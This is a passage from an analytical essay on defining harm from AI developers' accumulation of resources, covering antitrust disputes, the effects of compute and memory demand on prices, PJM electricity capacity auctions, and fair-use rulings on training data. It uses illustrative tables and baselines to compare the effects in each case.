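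The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how much the study could support. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in an FTC press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the report but, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the part about future risks. He thought a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support predictions about the industry, and noted that the staff had disclaimed any analysis of the effect on competition. The staff used the word "market" only informally, so they had not defined a market, which is the first step of a legal case. But Ferguson accepted the underlying concern, writing that AI might be the biggest challenge yet to the large technology companies and that the Commission should stop them from blunting that threat by controlling AI innovators.

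### OpenAI's threat to stop supplying Cursor

Accumulated capabilities matter most directly in refusals to supply, since a developer with a leading model can decide who else may build on it. Companies are normally free to choose their customers. American courts have been more suspicious when a dominant firm ends a profitable arrangement with a rival than when it declines to start one, though they treat this exception as narrow. European law has another exception for inputs that rivals can't do without.

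In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool. SpaceX, the owner of the rival developer xAI, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and ruled out supplying new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX, which now owned both Twitter and xAI, to respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership.

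OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters story, reported that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. The companies did not publish the financial terms. According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted revenue before its stock-market flotation and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI, but neither guess has been confirmed.

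A competition case against the August decision would have been weak at several steps. The market might be AI models for programming, where Cursor could turn to other suppliers. Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's models at only 5% of the tool's AI traffic. Truell had reason to play down Cursor's dependence on OpenAI, and a small share of traffic can include the hardest tasks, but the figure still makes it difficult to argue that Cursor couldn't compete without OpenAI. OpenAI's stated reason was past breaches of contract, which is a recognised kind of justification, although a court would have asked whether it was the real reason.

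The result also depends on the baseline. Compared with its position before August, Cursor lost something if OpenAI kept to its plan to withhold new models until December. Compared with what the contract entitled it to, Cursor lost nothing, because OpenAI was allowed to cancel. A competition court would focus on the programmers who use Cursor, comparing their choice of tools with what they would otherwise have had. They never lost access to the older models, so their loss was probably small. The threat may still have had an effect, because OpenAI ended the dispute with stronger protections.

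### What the authorities were investigating in late 2026

By August 2026 Ferguson was chairman of the FTC. In a talk covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he described competition among developers of language models as "pretty ferocious", pointing to new models almost every week from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He saw the danger in chips, power and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze the developers that depend on it or a company could buy control of a chokepoint. Ferguson declined to say whether four or five major developers were enough, but he said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling.

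Frequent releases are good evidence that the leading developers compete with each other now, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could join them. The cost of matching last year's models can fall while the cost of building next year's rises, as the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute suggests. Under Ferguson's view, a developer could also be the victim of accumulation, for instance when a chip supplier raises its prices.

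The investigations that Bologa surveyed on 1 December are mostly consistent with this concern about suppliers:

- The FTC was reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses designs for processors. The question is whether Arm is using its control of those designs to gain an advantage as it starts to compete in data-centre chips.
- The Justice Department was reportedly examining Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia could lock up an important way of distributing models, or steer developers toward its own chips and software.
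- European regulators were scrutinising Nvidia's pledge to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' hardware. Ten civil society organisations had asked them for an investigation.

Bologa relies on press reports for the two American inquiries, and an inquiry can end without a case. All three matters concern suppliers or distribution, so none would test whether a model developer's own share of compute, data or capabilities had become harmful.

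The Hugging Face purchase also shows how accumulation can fall below the threshold for merger review. European merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in annual sales within the EU, and Hugging Face's total revenue is about $150 million. Revenue is a poor measure of a company that matters because of how many developers use its platform, just as training compute is a poor measure of a developer's total capacity. European regulators had already reviewed Nvidia's small acquisition of the Israeli start-up Run:ai. Nvidia challenged their power to do so, and Bologa reports that the European Court of Justice was due to rule in December 2026.

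### The dispute over an exemption for a slowdown

Competition law can also hinder developers from agreeing to accumulate less. A legislature could cap the three developers in the earlier example at a combined 40 units of compute. If the developers agreed on the same cap themselves, a court might treat it as an unlawful agreement to restrict output, even though each could lawfully buy less on its own.

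This became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) describes his request as one for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. By 7 October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

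Supporters of an exemption can point to a real legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and that existing statutory protections cover it only in part. Public safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. Private plaintiffs can also sue, regardless of the authorities' view. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered a suit, filed within days of the essay, claiming that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers.

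Opponents answer that companies can already work together on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports a similar position from several current and former officials, including Khan and Jonathan Kanter, her former counterpart at the Justice Department. Stanley Woodward, the department's current antitrust head, also took this position and invited developers to bring him concrete concerns. Others suspect the companies' motives. Ferguson said that firms asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers to protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026)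 calls the request for a waiver a ruse.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating sharing safety information and coordinating on development as the same activity. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. That is a good precedent for sharing a newly discovered weakness in a model, but as the Mondaq article explains, it doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, on capabilities or on when to release a model. The opponents therefore have the better argument about safety conversations, while the supporters are right that a joint limit on pace would be legally risky. That risk isn't enough reason for Congress to remove it, because an agreement that slows dangerous research could also protect the incumbents from new rivals.

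The subscribers' lawsuit shows that a finding of harm depends heavily on whose interests count. Suppose the developers' agreement delays their next models by six months. A subscriber who pays $20 a month loses by having an older model during that time. If the delay also prevents a serious cyberattack, she gains as a member of the public, as do many people who have never paid for an AI service. A court applying the consumer-welfare standard would easily recognise her loss as a customer but might not be able to weigh the wider gain against it. The question remained open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) set out contributors' views on whether existing law was sufficient or the agencies needed to give clearer guidance.

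### Building a counterfactual in a young market

In an established industry, an authority can estimate a contract's effect by comparing current prices with those from before it was signed or in regions where it doesn't apply. These comparisons are little help with AI developers. Billion-dollar partnerships with cloud companies began to form or grow in 2023, when the generative AI market was only beginning, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare. The leading models are also sold worldwide, so few regions are unaffected.

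Experts disagree even about which way the market would otherwise have moved. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* leaves open whether the large models will challenge today's dominant technology companies or strengthen them. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in railway history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Such a bust could also change the comparison, because an authority reviewing a takeover would have to decide whether the smaller company would have survived without it.

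A small change in such a forecast greatly changes the estimated harm. Suppose a new cloud company would have cut a price from $10 to $8 by entering the market, but an exclusive contract may have kept it out. If the chance of entry was 30%, the expected loss to customers is 60 cents per purchase. If the chance was 5%, the loss is 10 cents. Nobody has enough experience of this market to choose confidently between the two probabilities.

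Courts have sometimes accepted a less complete counterfactual. In 2001 a US appeals court found that Microsoft had unlawfully obstructed Netscape's web browser, which might have grown into a threat to Windows. The government had to show only that conduct of that kind appeared reasonably capable of helping Microsoft keep its monopoly, not what Netscape would have become, although the court wanted clearer proof of causation before it would approve a break-up. Under this approach, the dominant firm bears some of the consequences of that uncertainty. The approach is less useful for AI developers, because Microsoft already had a monopoly in operating systems and it is much less clear that any developer has one in models.

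In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026), an economist at the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes that authorities watch a dashboard of six indices. She wants to know whether newcomers can challenge established firms and whether those firms can shut them out. The weight of each index differs between technologies and over time. The measures, scores and weights below are invented to show how such a dashboard might apply to AI developers. A score of 10 is the most competitive.

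| Aoki's index | A possible measure | Score | Weights stressing innovation | Weights stressing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | How far prices exceed costs | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entry and scaling | New developers that reach the frontier | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Innovation | How fast the best models improve | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Market mobility | How often the leader changes | 7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
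| Switching | How easily customers can change supplier | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Access to strategic inputs | Share of compute that newcomers can rent | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | | 6.1 | 3.9 |

An authority can observe most of these things now, without imagining a market that never existed, and could notice a problem earlier than it would through a lawsuit. In this example, innovation is fast but access to compute is poor. This matches the combination Ferguson described in August, of fierce rivalry among developers and danger in the inputs they need to buy.

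But the dashboard describes the state of a market without identifying who made it worse. A low score for access to inputs could come from exclusive contracts, one developer's purchases or a factory that is behind schedule. The weights also help determine what counts as harm, as a baseline does in a definition of harm. If an authority investigates whenever the average falls below 5, the same six scores lead to an investigation under one set of weights but not the other.

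## Compute: what others lose when one developer buys scarce supply

A developer that buys chips at the market price rarely breaks competition law, but the purchase can leave other people with fewer chips, more expensive computers or higher electricity bills. Anyone defining harm has to decide whether those losses count. They occur because compute used by one buyer is unavailable to others, and its supply grows slowly. A memory factory or power station takes years to build, and until it opens, sellers can serve a large new buyer only by selling less to everyone else.

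### How a large order affects other buyers

If prices are free to move, they rise until other users give up enough of the good. For small changes, a standard approximation is:

price rise in % ≈ extra demand as % of the market ÷ (*d* + *s*)

Let *d* be the percentage by which other users cut their purchases for each 1% rise in price, and *s* the percentage by which sellers expand supply. Suppose a developer orders chips equal to 10% of the market, and *d* is 0.5. In the first months *s* is close to zero, so the price rises by about 20% and other users buy 10% fewer chips. Three years later, new factories may have raised *s* to 1.5. The price is then about 5% higher than it would have been without the order, and other users buy 2.5% fewer chips. If users have trouble doing without the good, *d* is smaller and the price rises further.

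When prices can't adjust, people have to wait for supply. Marciniak mentions parts of London where data centres compete for limited grid capacity and housing projects have run into delays. A builder who waits three years for a grid connection is worse off even if the price hasn't changed. Training-compute thresholds don't measure any of these effects.

### Losses that reach people only through prices

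A pecuniary effect, in economics, is a loss that someone suffers only through a change in prices. Economists often leave such effects out of social cost because the extra money one person pays is income for another. Suppose chip time costs $2 an hour, supply is fixed at 100 hours, and existing users buy all of it. A developer then bids the price up to $3 and buys 20 hours, leaving 80 for the others.

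| Party | What happens | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users | Pay $80 more for the hours they keep, and give up 20 hours worth $2.50 each that used to cost them $2 | Loss of $90 |
| Sellers | Sell the same 100 hours for $1 more each | Gain of $100 |
| Developer | Pays $60 for 20 hours | At least zero, or it wouldn't have bought them |

The total gain is at least $10, because the hours have gone to the buyer who would pay the most for them. On this view, the developer has imposed no social cost.

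But the existing users are still $90 worse off than they would be without the developer's order. A definition of harm is about what happens to particular people, so their loss matters even though the sellers gained more. A definition that counted every pecuniary loss would be too broad, though, because almost any purchase of a scarce good would then harm somebody. A family that buys a house, for example, bids up prices for other families.

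Economists do count pecuniary effects when willingness to pay is a poor guide to value. A developer might buy chips to keep them from a rival and leave them in a warehouse, so that its $60 reflects what it gains from weakening the rival. Nozick expected rising prices to deter anyone from buying up a whole supply, but a buyer that gains enough from a shortage may be willing to pay them. A university laboratory's research might be worth $1,000 to the public, but the laboratory can't borrow against benefits that go to strangers, so a developer with a less valuable use can outbid it.

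The $10 total also gives equal weight to a dollar gained by a chipmaker's shareholder and a dollar lost from a household's heating budget. A government may reasonably reject that weighting. If a regulator caps the price, the shortage remains, and users may lose through queues or power cuts instead of higher prices.

### Memory chips and OpenAI's letters of intent

DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones, and AI chips use a specialised form of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with the Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK hynix, which planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts many chips. The announcement didn't include a date for reaching the target or the number of wafers OpenAI had ordered.

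Tom's Hardware put 900,000 wafers at around 40% of the world's DRAM output. According to the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES, the parties had signed a letter of intent for "as many as" that number. Clubic's *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale* reports that the letters were not binding orders and that no chips had changed hands. It uses an estimate of 2.25 million wafers a month for world capacity. What everyone else stood to lose depends on how the manufacturers met the target:

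- If they took all 900,000 wafers from existing capacity, other buyers would have 1.35 million left, a cut of 40%.
- If they built new capacity for all 900,000, other buyers would keep their 2.25 million, and OpenAI would take 29% of a larger total.
- If OpenAI never bought the wafers, other buyers would also keep 2.25 million, but they might still pay more because everyone expected a shortage.

Clubic reports that the price of a 32-gigabyte memory kit at the French retailer LDLC rose from €139 to more than €340 within weeks. Memory's share of HP's cost of making a computer rose from 15–18% to 35%. Such reports usually compare prices with those before October, which is the prior-state baseline. On that baseline, the buyer of one kit lost about €200.

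Much less of that €200 can be attributed to OpenAI. Samsung, SK hynix and the American manufacturer Micron had already moved production toward HBM and server memory, which earn them more than memory for home computers. Micron had also decided to close Crucial, its consumer brand. The research firm TrendForce expected data centres to absorb 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. If OpenAI's share of data-centre memory matched its 10% to 15% share of operating AI compute, it would use about 7% to 10% of the world's memory. This estimate is very rough and probably too high, because many data centres do little AI work, but it is far below 40%.

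Clubic nevertheless blames OpenAI's deals for triggering a crisis that was already likely. Its account has weak points. It claims that neither manufacturer knew the other was signing, although OpenAI announced both partnerships together after both groups' chairmen attended the same meeting with South Korea's president. Clubic also credits the first fall in prices, about 7% in March 2026, to a Google paper on compressing the memory that models need. Google published the paper on 24 March, so it had about a week to affect that month's prices. Even after that fall, prices were about four times their earlier level.

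A definition of harm based on accumulation has trouble covering a price rise driven by expectations. If OpenAI took no wafers, it accumulated nothing, but a student who paid €340 for memory still lost the money. The loss would come from what OpenAI announced and how traders reacted. A rule writer could cover such losses by including public commitments to buy in the definition, but a developer would then be responsible partly for other people's mistaken guesses.

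A year later, OpenAI was apparently short of memory itself. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes securing enough chips as one of two mounting challenges for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as he visited South Korea. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more* reports that he left without announcing a deal. Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, and SK hynix was booked through 2029. Altman would probably not have needed to make the trip if OpenAI had actually secured 40% of the world's memory.

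Shortly before his trip, Altman called it "quite terrible" that so much DRAM sits in personal computers. This argument about value has some force, since most home computers sit idle for much of the day. But a family that can't afford a laptop at the new price may need one just as much as before.

### Electricity in the PJM region

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid in 13 American states and the District of Columbia. It holds capacity auctions, in which power plants bid for payments to be available in a later year, and customers pay for this through their bills. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25, then $269.92, $329.17 and $333.44 in the next three auctions. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a price of $325 for the latest auction, held in July, which was the most the rules allowed.

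Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent monitor, has estimated what these auctions would have cost without data centres (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). By its estimate, data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction, and for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total over the last four auctions. The data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts grew over the same period from 7,927 megawatts to 21,470.

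This is an absence baseline for a whole industry: the monitor removes the data centres and puts nobody in their place. Other people have compared the same $16.4 billion with other situations:

| Situation compared with the July 2026 auction | Charges | Result for customers |
|---|---|---|
| The auction before it | $16.4 billion | No change |
| The auction for 2024/25 | $2.2 billion | Loss of $14.2 billion |
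| The same auction without data centres | $10.1 billion | Loss of $6.3 billion |
| The same auction without a price cap | $29.7 billion | Gain of $13.3 billion |

The last row is a political claim as well as a calculation. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that Maryland's governor announced $13.3 billion in savings from the cap. The saving was real if the auction would otherwise have had no cap, but customers' bills did not fall by that amount. PJM also notes that the $16.4 billion does not equal the cost to customers, because many suppliers have their own plants or contracts and don't pay the auction price.

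The two sides in this winter's dispute also used different baselines. The monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted PJM to delay its December auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from*). The monitor had warned that data-centre forecasts could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board refused, and its chair said the cap would keep costs from rising above current levels (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). Both could be right, because the monitor compared the auction with one without data centres, while the chair compared it with the last one.

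These comparisons can give very different results for wholesale electricity prices. A megawatt-hour cost $114.50 in the first half of 2026, about $38 more than the $76.16 it cost a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics attributes only about $11 of the 2026 price to data centres, but it counts only their effect through the capacity market, as Utility Dive (2026) notes of a similar estimate. Data centres also raise the price of energy and the cost of power lines, so their whole effect is probably more than $11.

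The increase has other causes too. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) attribute the slow construction of new power plants to problems with permits and sites, and to equipment shortages. In a report on an earlier auction, PJM attributes its shortage to both the surge in data centres and supply-chain problems. The loss to other customers needed both data centres and slow construction, so subtraction cannot divide it between them. The same data centres would have cost other customers much less if construction had been faster, and slow construction would have mattered less without the data centres.

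In choosing which demand to subtract, the monitor also assumes that some customers were there first. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that PJM's failure to adapt "imposes costs on other customers", but every customer's demand raises the price in a tight market. Removing all the region's air conditioners from the forecast would also cut the charges by billions, yet nobody proposes to bill their owners for the difference. As with the other users in the Shapley example, this assumes that households have a prior claim, perhaps because they chose their air conditioners when power was cheap.

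### Dividing the bill among developers

The $6.3 billion belongs to no developer in particular. Dividing it would require at least three things:

- the demand from AI alone, since data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments;
- each developer's part of that demand, including the part in buildings it rents;
- a rule for dividing a loss that many users caused together.

Some of the records may soon improve. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* describes a registry that PJM has proposed to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), covering any site that draws 50 megawatts or more. The registry would fill a gap. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, from theenergynewsbeat, quotes FERC's concern that some large loads "may never have been accounted for". But the registry would still not identify the tenants at each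 site, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so much of their demand would appear under a landlord's name.

Suppose complete records showed one developer with 1,000 megawatts. A proportional rule would assign it 1,000 ÷ 21,470 of the $6.3 billion, or about $293 million. The but-for test would probably assign it nothing, because the auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needed for reliability, even at the maximum price. Without this developer, the shortage would still have been almost 5,900 megawatts and the price would very likely have stayed at $325. Other customers might have paid slightly more, because fewer users would have shared the same total, but they would have had a slightly larger reserve of power. The Shapley value would give the developer some share of the cost, but calculating it would require rerunning the auction for every combination of developers.

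PJM's own proposal uses a different rule. PJM plans to cover the shortage with a one-time purchase of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years. Phillips reports that an amended version from October allocates the cost by how much large loads grow between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29. If PJM applied this to individual developers, one that had 1,000 megawatts in 2026 and stopped growing would pay nothing, while a newcomer that grew from zero to 500 would pay. The rule is easy to administer and gives developers a reason to limit growth now, but it favors those that built up their load early.

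### Universities and small firms

When scarcity raises the price of compute, many researchers and start-ups have to buy less because their budgets are fixed. A laboratory with a $1 million grant can rent 500,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour but only about 333,000 at $3, so it has to run fewer experiments. A large developer facing the same increase can raise more money or pass some of the cost on to customers.

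Money is also not always enough to get compute. Vipra and Myers West reported in 2023 that Microsoft was rationing access to its hardware and that customers of other cloud companies faced delays. Start-ups needed credits or some other arrangement with a large technology company. Marciniak adds that rich firms can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. A start-up founded after those reservations might have a complaint on the absence baseline, though not on the prior-state baseline.

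Vipra and Myers West noted that the largest model developed in academia had used only 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. This figure compares two models at an early stage of the current boom and does not measure what universities lost to any buyer. Suppose a university goes from 100 chips to 200 while a developer goes from 10,000 to 40,000. The ratio falls from 1% to 0.5%, although the university has twice as many chips as before. The ratio also does not show whether the university is better or worse off than it would have been without the developer.

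To test whether one developer caused a loss, a regulator would need records of requests that cloud companies turned down or delayed, with the reason for each. It would then have to estimate whether the laboratory that made the request would have got the chips if that developer had bought fewer. In many cases another large customer would have taken them. Marciniak's sufficiency baseline for public-interest research avoids this problem, but falling below it would not show that any developer had harmed the laboratory.

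Developers who contribute to the shortage can also relieve it by giving researchers free computing time. Marciniak thinks these credits give universities tools they could not otherwise afford but may steer research toward topics that suit the donor's platform. A laboratory that accepts the credits could have more compute than in any of the baselines but less freedom to choose what it studies.

### Pollution and water

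When electricity or chip prices rise, sellers receive the extra money that buyers pay. If a developer can't get enough power from the grid, it might install gas turbines next to its data centre. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which can irritate the lungs of people nearby. By contrast with a price rise, nobody receives the neighbours' loss as income, so economists count the pollution as a social cost without the qualifications that apply to pecuniary effects.

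The baseline is also easier to find. If a permit allows 100 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year and the site emits 130, the excess is 30 tonnes. This is an entitlement baseline, so a regulator doesn't need to estimate how the chip market would have developed without the developer. Inspectors can measure emissions at the chimney and attribute them to the site, even though other companies were building data centres at the same time. Tracing a particular case of asthma to the site would be much harder.

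At 90 tonnes the developer complies with its permit, but the neighbours still breathe dirtier air than they would without the turbines. On the absence baseline they are worse off, just as electricity customers are when a data centre pays its bills in full and prices rise. But an agency has already decided, through a public procedure, how much of the neighbours' loss the developer may impose, whereas no agency issues permits for raising the price of memory.

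Such procedures can also leave out effects. Marciniak describes conflicts in Santiago, Chile, where data centres may add to the demand for water in a region already short of it. A Chilean environmental court required the assessment of one project, Cerrillos, to take climate effects into account. Before that ruling, a developer could have satisfied the assessment without anyone considering how a drier climate would change the value of the remaining water to its neighbours.

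### When large orders bring new supply

Defenders of large purchases can argue that the purchases pay for the factories and power stations that end the shortage. A manufacturer with a buyer for next year's memory can borrow to build a new production line, and other customers may later benefit from the extra capacity. OpenAI presented its Korean partnerships as a way to increase the supply of memory. The argument is plausible, though a production target is weaker evidence for it than a finished factory.

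A hypothetical example shows how much the judgment of harm then depends on the date. Suppose a small firm buys one unit of memory each year, and the price would stay at $100 without the developer's order.

| Year | Price with the order | Firm's total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 | Loss of $60 |
| 2 | $140 | Loss of $100 |
| 3 | $100 | Loss of $100 |
| 4 | $70 | Loss of $70 |
| 5 | $60 | Loss of $30 |
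| 6 | $60 | Gain of $10 |

A court would correctly find a loss of $100 if it heard the firm's complaint in year 2, and a small gain if it heard the complaint in year 6. But the gain reaches only people who are still buying in year 6. A firm that closed in year 2 because it couldn't afford memory gets none of it, and neither does a student who needed a computer only in year 1.

The result also depends on what would have happened to prices anyway. If better manufacturing would have cut the price by $10 every year, from $100 in year 1 to $50 in year 6, the firm's losses add up to $140 by the end of year 6, even though it pays the same prices as in the table. Memory usually gets cheaper over time, so a defender of large orders has to show that the price later fell faster than it would have without them.

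There is little sign yet that high prices have brought new electricity supply. PJM's July auction attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and improvements to existing ones, against a shortage of 6,831. Power stations take years to build, so more supply may still come. Lahvis and colleagues doubt it will, because each auction guarantees a price for only one year and investors don't know how much data-centre demand will appear or what the rules will be. PJM also warns that a price cap can reduce investment, so customers who save money in 2028 because of the cap could face a larger shortage in 2032.

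Timing also limits how much of a future shortage can be blamed on data centres. The monitor, quoted in RTO Insider, accepts that supply in the region might eventually have become tight without them, but slowly enough for the market to adjust. If prices would have reached the same level by 2035 anyway, for example, data centres made them rise sooner. Customers pay more in the years before then, but by 2035 prices are no higher than they would have been without data centres.

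Some of the loss also occurred before the demand existed. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centres not yet built, according to another Utility Dive article. If a developer cancels its plans, customers will have paid higher prices because of a data centre that never used any power.

The cost of building too much falls on different people in the memory and electricity markets. If AI demand collapses after memory makers have expanded, their shareholders lose money and buyers get cheap memory. PJM's proposed contracts for new generating capacity would last up to 15 years, and under its original plan all customers in a zone would have shared the cost. If the data centres had closed after five years, households could have kept paying for another ten.

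## Data: copying, exclusive access and damage to shared sources

Data is non-rival, so a developer that copies a novel doesn't deprive anyone else of it. A person who claims a loss must therefore show how it came about. An author might lose book sales or a licence fee. A competitor might find that a source it relied on has closed. A programmer might find that hardly anyone answers questions on a public forum any more.

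### Lost book sales

American copyright law lets people copy a work without permission if the copying is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. The fourth factor tests for harm, so a court applying it needs a baseline for comparison.

Two judges in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors to AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use (*Order on Fair Use*, 2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but thought most such cases should be decided against the developer (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025).

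Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria first considered whether people could read the books through Llama without buying them. They could not, because even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words of any book. He was more interested in market dilution, in which a model helps people produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even though none copies theirs. He expected this to hurt a little-known romance novelist or the author of a gardening guide much more than it would hurt Agatha Christie.

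Chhabria also chose a baseline for dilution. He compared the authors' position with a world in which language models exist but nobody trained them on copyrighted books. In an invented example, the author of a gardening guide now sells 7,000 copies a year:

| Situation compared with the author's actual sales | Copies sold | Author's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No language models exist | 10,000 | 3,000 |
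| Language models exist, but no developer trained on copyrighted books | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Every developer except Meta trained on copyrighted books | 7,050 | 50 |

Chhabria uses the second row as the baseline. It excludes the 2,000 sales that the author would have lost to models trained on older, out-of-copyright books. It also prevents Meta from arguing that its own restraint would have saved only 50 sales, because under the fourth factor courts consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's were widespread. This avoids the problem with applying the but-for test to three developers and one shortage. The baseline is sensible for deciding whether a kind of copying should be lawful, but it would overstate the harm Meta alone did to this author.

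The thirteen authors lost because they presented almost no evidence of dilution. They had not mentioned it in their complaint, and nothing they submitted compared their sales with and without such training. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books. That is weak evidence against dilution, since comparing sales before and after the release shows little about what they would have been without such training, and other companies' chatbots were already available by then. But the authors offered even less evidence. Chhabria stressed that the ruling covered only these thirteen people and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

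Alsup assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, and still found no harm of the relevant kind. He compared the authors' complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren doesn't enable one person to produce countless books with very little effort. That is a good reason to expect a larger loss, but it doesn't show that authors are entitled to protection from competition, any more than Nozick's shoemaker was. Chhabria's better argument for protecting them is that the model competes with the authors partly by drawing on their own creative expression.

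### Licence fees and circular reasoning

The thirteen authors relied mainly on another loss, arguing that Meta had damaged the market for licences to train on their books by not paying them for one. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of the fee that would have been due if permission were required, so if losing that fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

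Suppose a developer trains on a book whose author could have charged $3,000 for a licence. She has lost that $3,000 only if the law entitles her to charge for training, because otherwise the developer owed her nothing. The supposed loss therefore can't help decide whether she has that right. Philosophers who define harm relative to a default face the same circularity when they use harm to justify a new duty to share.

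Alsup reached the same result with a shorter argument. He accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to exploit it. Organisations representing rights holders disagree. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* points out that the statute refers to "potential" markets, which include markets that don't exist yet. Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* adds that developers already pay for training licences.

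Real payments for licences don't remove the circularity. A developer that sees a 20% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit might pay up to $2 million for a licence, even if a court would have found that it didn't need one. Part of the price may also be for clean files or early access to new articles rather than for permission.

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training nevertheless counted damage to a licensing market as harm. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a competitor to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal-research service, but Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's content. ROSS then obtained about 25,000 training memos that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law). In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court that this was not fair use. Mondaq's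 *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training, But Leaves Generative AI* explains that the judges found harm both to Westlaw's existing business and to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

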